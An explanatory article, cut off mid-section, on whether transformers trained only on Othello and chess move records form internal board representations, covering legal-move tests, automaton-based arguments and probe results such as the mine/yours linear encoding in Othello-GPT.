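# Emergent board-state world models in sequence models trained only on game moves

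## The question, the games and the models

A board-state world model is an encoding of a board-game position that forms inside a neural network as it learns to predict the next move in written game records. The records contain only moves, with no picture of the board, and nobody programs the rules into the network. Research on these encodings has concentrated on Othello and chess, and on transformers, the kind of network that underlies large language models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) described the best-known case, a small Othello transformer called Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) extended the work to chess with a smaller and a larger Chess-GPT.

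A network whose only input is the names of squares predicts legal moves nearly every time, and there are two possible explanations. It may have learned correlations between moves, so that after certain squares it gives certain others a high score. Li and colleagues use the phrase "surface statistics" for a long list of such correlations with no model of the process behind them. Or the network may use the sequence of moves to track which discs are where on the board, and derive the legal moves from that. Both explanations can lead to the same predictions on familiar games, so distinguishing them requires looking inside the network or testing it on unfamiliar play.

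Games suit this inquiry because a short program can compute the true board position after any list of moves. Researchers can then compare what they find in the network with that position, square by square.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, known for *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), held that "the world is its own best model", so an agent that can look again at its surroundings has little need for a central internal copy of them. The game networks seem to challenge that view, because they develop a copy of the board that nobody designed.

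### Othello and chess as written records

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Black moves first. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then turn over. A player with no such move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither side can move. Whoever has more discs wins. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) splits the rules into three conditions on a move: the square must be empty, the disc must trap something, and it must be that player's turn.

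Li and colleagues name squares with a letter for the row and a digit for the column, so C4 lies directly below B4. In this convention, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. The diagram shows the middle of the board at the start and after each of two moves.

```
      start        Black C5      White C6
     3 4 5 6       3 4 5 6       3 4 5 6
C    . . . .       . . B .       . . B W
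D    . B W .       . B B .       . B W .
E    . W B .       . W B .       . W B .
F    . . . .       . . . .       . . . .
```

Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4, and here chooses C5. D5, just below the new disc, is white, and E5, below that, is black, so D5 turns black. White now has one disc, on E4, and three legal replies. C4 would turn over D4, C6 would turn over D5, and E6 would turn over E5. White plays C6.

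The transcript of an Othello game so far is "C5, C6". Each move changed the colour of the disc on D5, although D5 does not appear in the transcript. Legal moves depend on the discs' colours. Black can now play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If White had played C4 instead of C6, Black could have played B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3.

The transcript also doesn't record who made each move. Counting odd and even entries usually identifies the player, but Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that a missed turn breaks the count and the input doesn't mark missed turns. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the game as a fixed update process in which the list of moves and the rules together determine exactly one board at every step. A person who knows the rules could therefore reconstruct the position, but the network is given only the list.

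A chess game in PGN, the standard text format, begins with a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Letters name columns and digits name rows, the reverse of the Othello convention above. The number before each period gives the turn, in which White moves first and Black second. A square on its own means a pawn move, so both players start by advancing a pawn. "Nf3" means that White then moves a knight to f3. The entry normally leaves out the knight's starting square, so a reader must already know where the knights stand to tell which one moved and from where.

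### How a transformer processes a transcript

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, the units in its fixed vocabulary. Othello-GPT has one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start occupied). Chess-GPT has one token per character, so "Nf3" is three tokens.

In next-token prediction, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Gradient descent then lowers the penalty through many small changes to the network's parameters. If players choose among the legal moves at random, the best possible forecast gives each of n legal moves the probability 1/n. After C5, the best forecast is one third each for C4, C6 and E6, and zero for the other 57 squares. Training on random games therefore rewards the network only for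 getting the set of legal moves exactly right. In human games, the best forecast also depends on which legal moves people prefer.

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in all the models described here. The vectors start out random, so nothing in them indicates that C4 is next to B4. If the geometry of the board matters to the predictions, the network has to learn it during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention copies information into the vector at each position only from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors' contents. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

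Both parts add their results to the running vector and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for this way of viewing the network, in which the running vector bears the name residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

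h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention(ℓ) + Δ_feed-forward(ℓ)

where h is the residual stream at one position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts h into a score for every token, and the scores into probabilities. Othello-GPT thus produces, for a transcript of 20 moves, a grid of 20 positions by 8 layers with 512 numbers in each cell. These numbers are the activations in which researchers look for a board.

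In a long game, the eight-layer network cannot track the board as a programmer would, by keeping one board and updating it after every move. Information moves from an earlier position in the sequence to a later one only through attention, and each such step takes one layer. A chain of updates from move to move could therefore have at most eight steps, while an Othello game can last 60 moves. If the network computes the board at all, it must do much of the work for many moves in parallel.

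### Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT

Li and colleagues wanted to know how much a network could learn from the sequence alone, so they kept built-in hints to a minimum. They contrast this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose designers wanted it to win and gave it the structure of the board and the rules. They trained two versions of Othello-GPT, a synthetic version on random legal games and a championship version on games between human players. The team collected 7,605 of the human games from one website and 132,921 from another.

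| | Othello-GPT, synthetic | Othello-GPT, championship | Chess-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 8 | 8 or 16 |
| Parameters | about 25 million | about 25 million | 25 or 50 million |
| One token is | a move | a move | a character |
| Vocabulary | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| Longest input | 59 moves | 59 moves | 1,023 characters, about 184 moves |
| Games | 20 million for training, 3.8 million for validation | 140,526, before an 80/20 split into training and validation | 16 million |
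| Source of games | random legal play | human competition | human play on the website Lichess |

The championship version had about 112,000 training games after the split, against 20 million for the synthetic one. Any comparison between the two therefore mixes a difference in the kind of play with a difference of almost 180 times in the number of games. Follow-up work had read and edited the board successfully in the synthetic version but had done poorly with a network trained on human games, and Karvonen suspected that the small dataset was the cause. Karvonen could test this with chess, because billions of human games are available online. Karvonen downloaded 16 million, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two championship Othello collections.

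The chess task is harder. The network has to learn how to write moves and number turns as well as which moves are legal, and each square can be empty or hold any of twelve kinds of piece. The players also differ in skill, which affects what the next character is likely to be. Their average rating was 1,690 on the Elo scale, a standard measure of chess skill. Still, the models are tiny compared with commercial systems. The smaller Chess-GPT trained in 72 hours on one consumer graphics card.

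Li and colleagues released their trained network, and other researchers now study it too. Garg, for example, ran new measurements on it in 2026. Other groups train new networks with the same design. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used the same 8 layers, 512 dimensions and 59-token input in *MetaOthello*, for a family of Othello-like games with altered rules.

### Three senses of "world model"

Authors use the term "world model" loosely. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) finds it applied to simulators, next-observation predictors, learned summaries of a state, and any knowledge a large generative model contains. For the game networks, we need to distinguish three senses.

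The term "world model" has three senses. In the weakest sense, a network has a world model if an observer can read the state of the board from its activations. In a stronger sense, the network must also use that state to make its predictions. In the third sense, a world model predicts the board that would follow from a given board and move.

The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* uses a story to illustrate the difference between a board state that can be read from a model and one that the model uses. Two friends play Othello while a crow on the windowsill announces moves and arranges seeds to match the position. Anyone can read the game from the seeds, but that alone does not establish that the crow uses them to choose its moves. One friend then secretly rearranges some of the seeds, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the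 new arrangement, which gives reason to think that it relies on them.

Chawla and colleagues describe a game as a triple (B₀, V, U), where B₀ is the starting board, V maps a board to its set of legal moves, and U maps a move and a board to the next board. A readable state is an encoding of the current board B. The network uses that state if it computes its predictions from B with something equivalent to V. A predictive model, the third sense, would also have to apply an equivalent of U to a move not yet played. This is what "world model" usually means in reinforcement learning and robotics, and *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes it as a transition function, S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)), where S is the state and A is the action. Next-move training does not require this kind of prediction. The network has to account for how past moves changed the board, but it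 can score the next move without working out its effect.

Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, and set aside the reinforcement-learning sense. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish a weak sense, in which the state is readable, from a strong one, in which it must be coherent, causally used and able to support generalization to new situations.

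### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned the first two senses into conditions that an experiment can check. They treat the network as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y and split it at an intermediate point Z, so that f₁ maps X to Z and f₂ maps Z to Y. The parts of the definition apply to Othello-GPT as follows.

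| Symbol | Meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the game in progress |
| α | observation, from W to X | writing down the square of each move |
| X | input | the transcript |
| Z | internal state | activations after some layer |
| Y | output | scores for the 60 squares |
| M | the world model | the content of the 64 squares |
| φ₁ | modelling function, from W to M | looking at the board |
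| g | readout, from Z to M | a probe, meaning a small classifier trained on activations |

The network contains the world model M if φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. This means that describing the board by looking at it (φ₁) gives the same result as writing down the game's moves (α), running them through the first part of the network (f₁) and applying the readout (g) to the activations.

This condition alone is too easy to meet, because with an elaborate enough g, the readout could itself compute the board from any activations that preserve the list of moves. The definition therefore restricts both φ₁ and g to classes of simple functions chosen in advance, for example weighted sums for g. It also allows approximate equality, since real networks make errors.

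To exclude trivial cases, a world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. In Othello, whether a square is occupied fails this test. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that occupancy is a linear function of the transcript, because discs never leave the board. Disc colour is not such a simple function, because later moves can flip discs. Garg tested a predictor that is given where each disc was placed, who placed it and how long ago, but does not compute flips. It gets about 80% of squares right, against 46% for chance. A readout of the board therefore has to beat 80% to be evidence that flips are tracked.

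The other condition is that the world model be "emergent", meaning that no simple function could recover it from the output Y, so the task does not require the model to output it. Othello-GPT's output concerns where a disc may go next and does not directly list who owns the discs already on the board. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A world model can meet all these conditions and still go unused, if f₂ draws on some other part of Z. A causal world model, which corresponds to the used state, therefore has a separate definition. It is causally complete if M alone determines the whole output, through some function φ₂ from M to Y with φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. The weaker version requires only that M determine some varying aspect of the output. For Othello-GPT, that aspect could be which squares receive high scores. In Chess-GPT, the board can hardly determine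 the whole output, because the best forecast also depends on the players' skill. Finally, a world model is "local" if the conditions hold only for some states of the world, which is possible for networks trained only on sensible human play.

The definition deliberately depends on what is inside the network and gives no credit for accuracy. The researchers who proposed it point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Legal play alone therefore doesn't establish a world model in any of the three senses, though it gives researchers a reason to look for one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues, uses behavioural tests of whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single underlying state. Such tests cannot locate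 an encoding, but they can provide evidence against the claim that the predictions depend on one coherent board.

Probes test for the readable state. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful probe may learn the task itself, and that the network may not use what the probe finds. Interventions test for the used state. In these, researchers alter the activations and check whether the predictions change to fit the altered board. Dissecting the network's components can also test for the used state, if it traces the path from the moves to the board and from the board to the prediction. Transfer to new tasks or changed rules is evidence about generalization in van Duijn and colleagues' strong sense.

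None of this is evidence of a model that predicts later states. The 2025 definition leaves the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet every condition and still be unable to work out the board one move ahead. Cao and colleagues argue for the same reason that decoding states reveals little about how a network captures the dynamics of a game. Evidence for a predictive model would have to involve positions reached by moves not yet in the transcript.

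## What legal play shows

Researchers judged these networks by their moves before anyone looked inside them. A network that keeps predicting legal moves in unfamiliar games must have some way to track the game, even if only approximately, and it may track only part of the board. Legal-move rates are evidence about what the predictions depend on, including whether the network uses a board state.

### Chess prompts that stop halfway through a move

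In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a forerunner of Othello-GPT, a 12-layer transformer, on chess games. Their notation gives each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, without naming the piece. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is "f1b5", which the network reads as two tokens.

A prompt can therefore stop in the middle of a move. Take the game e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, with White to play. If the researchers add f1, the network's next token is a prediction of where the piece on f1 will go. That piece is a bishop, which can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network has not identified the piece, because bishops move only diagonally. A prediction of g2 would suggest that it has missed the white pawn on that square.

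The team trained separate networks on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from a collection of high-quality play. They tested each network on 1,000 positions, 51 to 100 moves into new games. For each position, they gave it one prompt with the piece the player actually moved next and another with a different piece that could legally move.

These prompts test both knowledge of the position and the choice of where to move the piece. To separate the two, the team trained a variant on games with a letter for the piece type, such as N for knight, before a random 15% of the moves in the largest training set and 25% in the smaller ones. In the test games, a letter appears only at the end. After the six moves above, the prompt N has two correct answers, f3 and b1, because White's knights stand there. The network only has to give the square of a piece of the right type that can move.

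| Legal predictions (%) | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending square, piece the player moved | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Ending square, another movable piece | 65.5 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Starting square from a letter, type the player moved | 91.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Starting square from a letter, another type | 89.3 | 98.6 | 99.6 |

With 200,000 games, the variant almost always finds the piece. Moving a piece legally is harder, especially one that a good player would have left alone. The network also learns something about which legal moves people prefer. It predicts the square the player actually moved to 52% of the time, against about 20% for a random choice among the legal squares.

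Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal predictions by cause. After training on 15,000 games, 168 of the 1,000 predictions for the piece the player moved broke that piece's movement rule. After 200,000 games, only one did. Other errors declined more slowly: moves through or onto a blocking piece fell from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's king in check fell from 40 to 12. These errors depend on several pieces at once, whereas a movement rule depends on the identity of one piece. They suggest that the network may avoid these harder errors by imitating its training games, without learning a general procedure.

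The network also did better when it could attend to the whole game. Limiting its attention to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, lowered the share of legal predictions from 74.0% to 69.5% with the smallest training set and from 97.7% to 95.8% with the largest. A piece may have stood on its square for more than 25 moves, in which case the limited network can't attend directly to the move that put it there.

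### Illegal moves in Othello and chess

Li and colleagues checked whether Othello-GPT's most probable next move was legal at every step of every validation game. The version trained on synthetic games erred 0.01% of the time, and the version trained on championship games erred 5.17% of the time. Over a 60-move game, the championship version would make about three illegal predictions, while the synthetic version would make about one every 170 games. An untrained network with the same design erred 93.29% of the time, so the trained networks' low error rates can't be explained by the rules allowing many moves.

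The number of training games differs greatly between the two versions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) varied this number in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language-model designs, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on portions of the same two collections. They tested each network on new games of the kind it had trained on. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the seven designs when trained from scratch.

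| Training games | Illegal moves, championship (%) | Illegal moves, synthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8 | 35.6–73.6 |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7 | 23.7–37.8 |
| About 120,000 (all championship games) | 3.6–5.7 | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6–21.2 |
| 2 million | – | 7.7–16.3 |
| All synthetic games | – | below 0.1 |

With equal numbers of training games, networks trained on human games made fewer illegal moves than those trained on random games. The championship version's small training set therefore explains its higher error rate better than its use of human games does. Human games also resemble each other more than random games do, which makes it easier for a network trained on them to do well when tested on other human games.

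A near-perfect score on single moves is a poor guide to how well a network produces even two in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also tested this. For networks trained on all the synthetic games, the error rate rose from below 0.1% on one move to between 2.8% and 5.5% on two, far more than two independent 0.1% risks of error would produce. For networks trained on all the championship games, it rose to between 21.9% and 28.1%.

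Karvonen measured legal-move rates of 99.6% for the 8-layer Chess-GPT and 99.8% for the 16-layer one. At 99.8%, a player making 40 moves per game would attempt an illegal move in about one game in 13, if the errors were independent.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on six datasets, using four training methods on each. The models' legal-move rates ranged from 94.65% to 99.98%. As in Othello, the number of games matters a great deal. With ordinary next-token prediction, models trained on 500,000 games had legal-move rates of 96.3% for random games and 96.4% for human games. Those trained on 10 million random games or 16 million human games reached about 99.9%.

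### Tests against memorisation

A network could predict legal moves by recalling games from its training data. To test this, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02%. Even if every mistake fell in games that open with C5, the error rate in those games would be about 0.08%. Recall of whole games cannot explain such a low rate for an opening that was absent from the training data.

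It had, however, seen some of the boards. Li and colleagues note that different sequences can lead to the same position, and this can happen within three moves. The sequences "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" both produce this board, with White to play:

```
     3 4 5 6
C    . . B W
D    . B B B
E    . W B .
F    . . . .
```

The network could learn which moves are legal in this position from games that open with D6. That would help it after C5 only if it treated the two sequences alike. A network that tracks the board would do so, but so might one that mostly ignores the order of moves. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against memorisation of games than against other shortcuts.

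Karvonen checked whether games played by Chess-GPT appeared in its training data. In a random sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from all the training games by turn 10 (20 moves). A new game can still consist of familiar fragments, so this result doesn't show whether the network responds to the position or to local patterns in the text.

Chess-GPT also plays reasonably well. Karvonen matched it against the chess program Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, which has an Elo rating of about 1,300. The 8-layer network won 46% of its games and the 16-layer network won 64%, counting a draw as half a win. In another run of 5,000 games, the 16-layer network won 69.6% from the normal starting position but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves.

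This drop could mean that the network loses track of unusual positions. Karvonen proposes instead that random moves look like weak play, and that the network continues the game as a weak player would. Its training rewards predicting people's moves, even bad ones. Playing strength is therefore an unreliable measure of how well the network tracks the board.

### What perfect legality would require

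In both games, the position determines which moves are legal, so a predictor that never errs must respond to the position in some way. Vafa and colleagues formalize this with a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that has finitely many states and reads one symbol at a time.

| Part | Meaning | In Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Q | states | all positions, including whose turn it is, plus a "reject" state |
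| Σ | symbols | the 60 squares where a player can move |
| δ | transition function | the position after a move, or "reject" if the move is illegal |
| q₀ | starting state | the opening position |
| F | accepting states | every state except "reject" |

An illegal move sends the automaton to the reject state, and no later move can bring it back. A transcript is legal if it ends in any other state.

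The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, defines a state without reference to a board. Two histories are equivalent if they allow exactly the same continuations, of every length. The smallest automaton for a game has one state for each group of equivalent histories. For example, "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5" are equivalent because White can reply with C4 or E6 after either, and all later legal continuations are also the same.

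Legal play requires a model to track only the differences that affect which later moves are legal, so states in this sense do not correspond one-to-one with boards. Two full Othello boards with different winners are the same state, because neither allows any further move. In chess, two histories can lead to identical boards but different states, because a king that has moved and come back can no longer castle.

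Vafa and colleagues say that a network recovers the automaton if, after every legal history, the continuations it can generate are exactly the legal ones. Exact next-token prediction is a condition on single moves. For every history s that leads to a state q, and for every move a,

m(a | s) > 0 if and only if δ(q, a) ≠ reject,

where m(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to a after s. The network must give some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one. Real networks give every token at least a little probability, so in practice the researchers set a small threshold, such as 1%, and ignore anything below it.

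They prove that the two conditions are equivalent. A network that generates exactly the legal continuations also generates exactly the legal single moves, since a single move is a continuation of length one. Conversely, a continuation is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal at the point it is played, so a network that is right about every single move after every history is also right about every continuation.

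A network that predicted next moves perfectly would thus break no rules of the game, even in a longer test. But its success, like that of the tic-tac-toe lookup table, would still describe only its outputs.

### Why almost perfect legality proves much less

No trained network is perfect, and the proof does not extend to nearly perfect ones. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with an invented game, cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows. A column is a legal choice until it holds n discs. The game continues until the grid is full, even if a player gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column.

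Now consider a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far. It contains no information about the board. It makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column, and if n is 1,000 there are few boards where it can. Each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, which makes 1,001 possibilities, and only one of them is full. The share of boards with no full column is

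(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

On more than 99% of boards, then, every choice this model can make is legal.

The Myhill–Nerode idea explains the failure. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which has 990 discs on one and 991 on the other, and all other columns are far from full. The same choices are legal on both boards for the next nine moves. The difference appears only if the players drop ten discs into the first column, because the tenth fits only on the board that started with 990. A test that checks only the next move will rarely detect that a model confuses these boards. Vafa and colleagues therefore base their measures of compression and distinction on longer continuations.

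### How far Othello and chess resemble this case

Legal moves are much harder to guess in Othello than in cumulative Connect-4. After the opening move C5, only three of the 60 playable squares are legal, and the set of legal moves changes with nearly every turn. A model that ignored the board would immediately start making illegal moves, as the untrained network's 93% error rate suggests.

A small version of the same problem occurs at the start of Othello. The boards after C5 and after D6 are different, but White has the same three replies, C4, C6 and E6, so a network that confused the two boards would make no mistake at that point. But if White then plays C6, Black can play C7 if the game opened with C5 and not if it opened with D6. The confusion would therefore cause an error one move later, whereas in the 1,000-row game it could go unnoticed for hundreds of moves. This makes an error rate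 of 0.01% at every step of millions of random Othello games far stronger evidence of sensitivity to the board than 99% legality in cumulative Connect-4.

The usual score is also lenient because it counts only the top prediction, so one legal square is enough, even if the network is wrong about the others. When Toshniwal and colleagues took as many predictions as there were legal ending squares, 85.6% of them were legal, compared with 97.7% for the top prediction alone. They expected a gap because many legal moves are rarely played, so training does little to make the network predict them, although exact next-token prediction would require all of them.

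Chess is closer to the Connect-4 case because some of its rules matter only occasionally. The player to move is in check on about 7% of boards (Marosi and Antal, 2026, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*). A model could ignore check on those boards and still make legal moves on most of the others.

The average hides failures of this kind. In some of Toshniwal and colleagues' tests, the king was in check and the prompt named a different piece to move. Their best-trained basic network left the king in check in 7 of 26 cases when the prompt named the piece the player had actually moved, and in 16 of 33 cases when it named another piece that could move.

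The end of the game is another rare event that depends on the whole board. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether their models predicted the end of a game after checkmate or stalemate and at no earlier point. The model trained on 16 million human games did so in 31% of cases. About 99.9% of its moves were legal, but the researchers call the share of legal moves "only a surface-level metric". Many human games stop early because a player resigns, which makes the end harder to learn. But a model trained on eight million games between chess programs, all played to the end, predicted the end correctly in only 25% of cases.

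A better behavioural test requires a model to use the board. Marosi and Antal built such a test after training chess models on games without any checks. They collected pairs of positions in which the king is in check, with the same two candidate moves for both positions. Only the first move is legal on one board, and only the second is legal on the other. A model with a fixed preference between the moves, for example because one is more common in the training games, gets one board wrong in every pair and scores zero. Guessing at random would get both boards right in a quarter of the pairs.

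The smallest of these models, with 9.7 million parameters, ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million did so in 78%. Their training games included no replies to check but contained indirect evidence, since a king may not step onto an attacked square in any position. Models trained on replies to check scored between 93% and 97%. Even the lower scores could not have come from a ranking of moves that ignores the board.

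## Reading the board from activations

Legal play suggests that these networks respond to the position, but it does not show how they represent it internally. Researchers use small classifiers called probes to test whether the board state can be read from the networks' activations.

### How a probe works

To probe Othello-GPT, researchers run the trained network on many games and save its activations after each move. A short program replays the same games to record the true content of every square. Each probe takes the 512 activations from one layer at one move and learns to output the content of one square (black, white or empty), so reading the whole board takes 64 probes. The network's own parameters stay fixed while the probes train. Li and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of this data and counted errors on the other 20%.

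The simplest kind is a linear probe,

p = softmax(Wx),

where x is the list of activations and W is a table of learned weights, with one row for each of the three answers. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations, which serves as the score for that answer. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities:

p(black) = exp(s_black) / [exp(s_black) + exp(s_white) + exp(s_empty)]

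and likewise for white and empty. Scores of 2 for black, 0 for white and −1 for empty, for example, become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

A weighted sum of the activations measures how far they extend in one direction in a 512-dimensional space. If a linear probe works, each possible state of a square has its own direction.

Li and colleagues also trained a nonlinear probe with two layers:

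p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

Here W₂ computes intermediate weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. ReLU lets the probe detect conditions that no single weighted sum can express, such as whether two properties agree.

### Separating the probe's work from the network's

A probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is right that often. More seriously, a powerful probe might itself compute the board from activations that only preserve the list of moves, in which case its accuracy would not show that the network had computed the board.

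Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, which they developed for probes of grammar. The researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. Nothing in the network can correspond to these labels, so any success comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

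selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity, the gap between the two scores, of only 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence that the activations encode the board. When Hewitt and Liang tested probes that label words by part of speech, linear probes had higher selectivity than two-layer probes of similar accuracy.

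As a different control, Li and colleagues kept the real labels but trained the probes on an untrained Othello-GPT with random parameters. Random parameters preserve some information about the moves, so a probe able to compute the board from the moves alone should do fairly well on this network too. The control is not perfect, because the trained network might compute partial results that a powerful probe then completes.

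### The first Othello results

The table gives the lowest and highest error rates that Li and colleagues found across the eight layers.

| Squares misread (%) | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Championship version | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Synthetic version | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, and even the best misclassified about 13 of the 64 squares on an average board. The best nonlinear probe misclassified about one. The same kind of probe still misclassified a quarter of squares in the untrained network, so it could not compute the board from just any activations that reflected the moves. Training had therefore greatly changed what the activations contained.

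The probes' low error rate on the untrained network, about 26%, can be explained without assuming that they detect disc colour. The list of moves directly determines which squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on the 47% of squares that are empty and on half of the remaining 53%. Its total accuracy would be about 73%, close to what the probes achieved on the untrained network.

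In the synthetic version, the nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. The network seems to compute the board state gradually, and some of the information becomes harder for the probe to read in the last layer. In the championship version, the error was lowest after the fourth layer, at 9.4%, or about six squares per board.

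Li and colleagues also varied the number of intermediate sums in the nonlinear probe. Larger probes were more accurate, which would be expected whether they were reading the board or partly computing it. Probes of moderate size were less accurate for squares that had changed very recently or long ago than for squares that had changed in between. The encoding therefore seems to lag behind changes and fade with time.

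Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. This would have been awkward for researchers who try to understand networks by finding meaningful directions in their activations. It also left open the objection, which van Duijn and colleagues repeat in their 2026 book, that the nonlinear probe itself had computed the board.

### Mine and yours

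Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had difficulty reading the board because of the labels. They used the same synthetic Othello-GPT but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe then read 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. With black and white as labels, their linear probes peaked at 75.0% and their nonlinear probes at 98.7%.

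An error rate of 0.4% is about one misread square in every four boards. The new labels contain the same information as the old ones if you know whose turn it is. They suit a linear probe much better because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and the turn. Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones, as long as nobody misses a turn.

| Number of the coming move | Player to move | Disc is | Disc's colour |
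|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Black | mine | black |
| Odd | Black | yours | white |
| Even | White | mine | white |
| Even | White | yours | black |

This pattern is an exclusive-or. The two columns determine the colour only in combination, because "mine" goes with black in one row and white in another, and so does an odd move number.

A short calculation shows that no weighted sum can reproduce the last column. Let a be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let b be +1 for an odd move number and −1 for an even one. Suppose that some linear score ua + vb + k is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The four rows require:

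- u + v + k > 0 (odd, mine, black)
- −u + v + k < 0 (odd, yours, white)
- u − v + k < 0 (even, mine, white)
- −u − v + k > 0 (even, yours, black)

Adding the two conditions for black gives 2k > 0, and adding the two for white gives 2k < 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

A nonlinear probe avoids this problem because ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) equals 2 when a and b have the same sign and 0 when they differ, which distinguishes black from white with only two intermediate sums per square. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could therefore have succeeded by reading "mine or yours" and the turn from the activations, then combining them. If so, the objection that the probe was computing something was partly right, but it computed only this small last step, and the network had already done the harder work of tracking the flips.

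A linear probe that can detect occupied squares but identifies their colours no better than chance should score about 73%. Nanda and colleagues' black-and-white probes scored close to that, with 74% to 75% at nearly every layer.

The mine/yours encoding makes sense for this task because the same network predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves would stay the same if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player. The network can therefore use one set of rules for both players, whereas a black/white encoding would require two sets or an extra conversion step.

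Transformers with fewer than eight layers also encode the board linearly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that researchers found linear board representations in 2023 in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and that the representations became stronger in deeper networks.

The papers report different baselines. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34% to 37% for linear probes on an untrained network, whereas Li and colleagues' error rates correspond to 71% to 73%. The lower figures are below even the 47% accuracy of always answering "empty", so they probably reflect poorly fitted probes. Nanda and colleagues' table also includes a better comparison, a baseline that looks up the most common content of each square at each point in the game. It is right 61.8% of the time without using any activations.

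### How much of the score depends on flips

An untrained network is a fairly weak standard. A stricter one is the record of disc placements without flips that Garg tested, which gets about 80% of squares right. Garg calls this the floor. Since the moves determine the board, the useful range lies between the floor and 100%. Garg scores a probe by the share of this range that it covers:

share = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

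| Probe on Othello-GPT | Accuracy | Floor | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

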